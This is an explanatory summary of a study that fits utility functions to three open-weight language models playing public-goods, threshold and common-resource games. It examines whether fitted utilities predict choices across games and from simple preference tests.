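Suppose a model recommends treatment when it puts the probability of illness at 30%, but not at 20%. If it maximizes expected utility, it must treat missing the illness as between 7/3 and 4 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. We can then predict that it will recommend treatment at 35% and not at 15%. Without knowing its probabilities, we couldn't tell whether a model recommended treatment because it gave a missed illness a lot of weight or just because it assigned illness a high probability.

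Abels and colleagues test whether utilities inferred from one situation predict choices in another. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) play three games with a scripted partner. In one, players contribute to a common fund. In another, they risk a loss if they contribute too little, and in the third, they can exhaust a shared resource. The utility function covers only the final results:

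U = m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + e·E.

X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's earnings, and E is the effect on the environment. In the model's preferences, m, q and e are the weights on earnings, inequality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The weight a is the partner's share of the weight on earnings.

Suppose each token a model contributes to the fund returns 0.5 tokens to the model and 0.7 to its partner, and the model cares only about earnings. If a = 0, each token it contributes lowers its utility by 0.5, so it should contribute nothing. If a = ½, each token raises its utility by ½·(−0.5 + 0.7) = 0.1, so it should contribute everything. The same value of a also affects what it should do in the other two games.

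Five more numbers describe imperfections in decision-making, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the last action or choosing at random. They make the description more flexible, since enough randomness is compatible with any behaviour. But a description that treats every choice as random can't predict new choices better than chance. For each model and set of instructions, the data covered 1,400 plays of each game, with up to five rounds per play.

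The full description predicted held-out choices better than simpler versions and better than the assumption that models plan perfectly. Descriptions fitted to one game still had some predictive value in the others. The study also used 15 simpler tests of preferences, ten established and five new, such as dividing money between two people. Utilities fitted to these tests didn't consistently predict choices in the games. A utility function can therefore help predict a model's behaviour in new situations, but researchers may not be able to find the right one by asking the model to choose between simple options.

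Two features of the experiment made prediction easier. Most of the models had instructions to care about particular things, such as the environment, so part of the consistency between games may come from their following the same instructions in each. The prompts also revealed the partner's strategy, so the researchers knew what the models had reason to expect. If a model had to guess what its partner would do, the researchers could mistake a pessimistic guess for selfishness.
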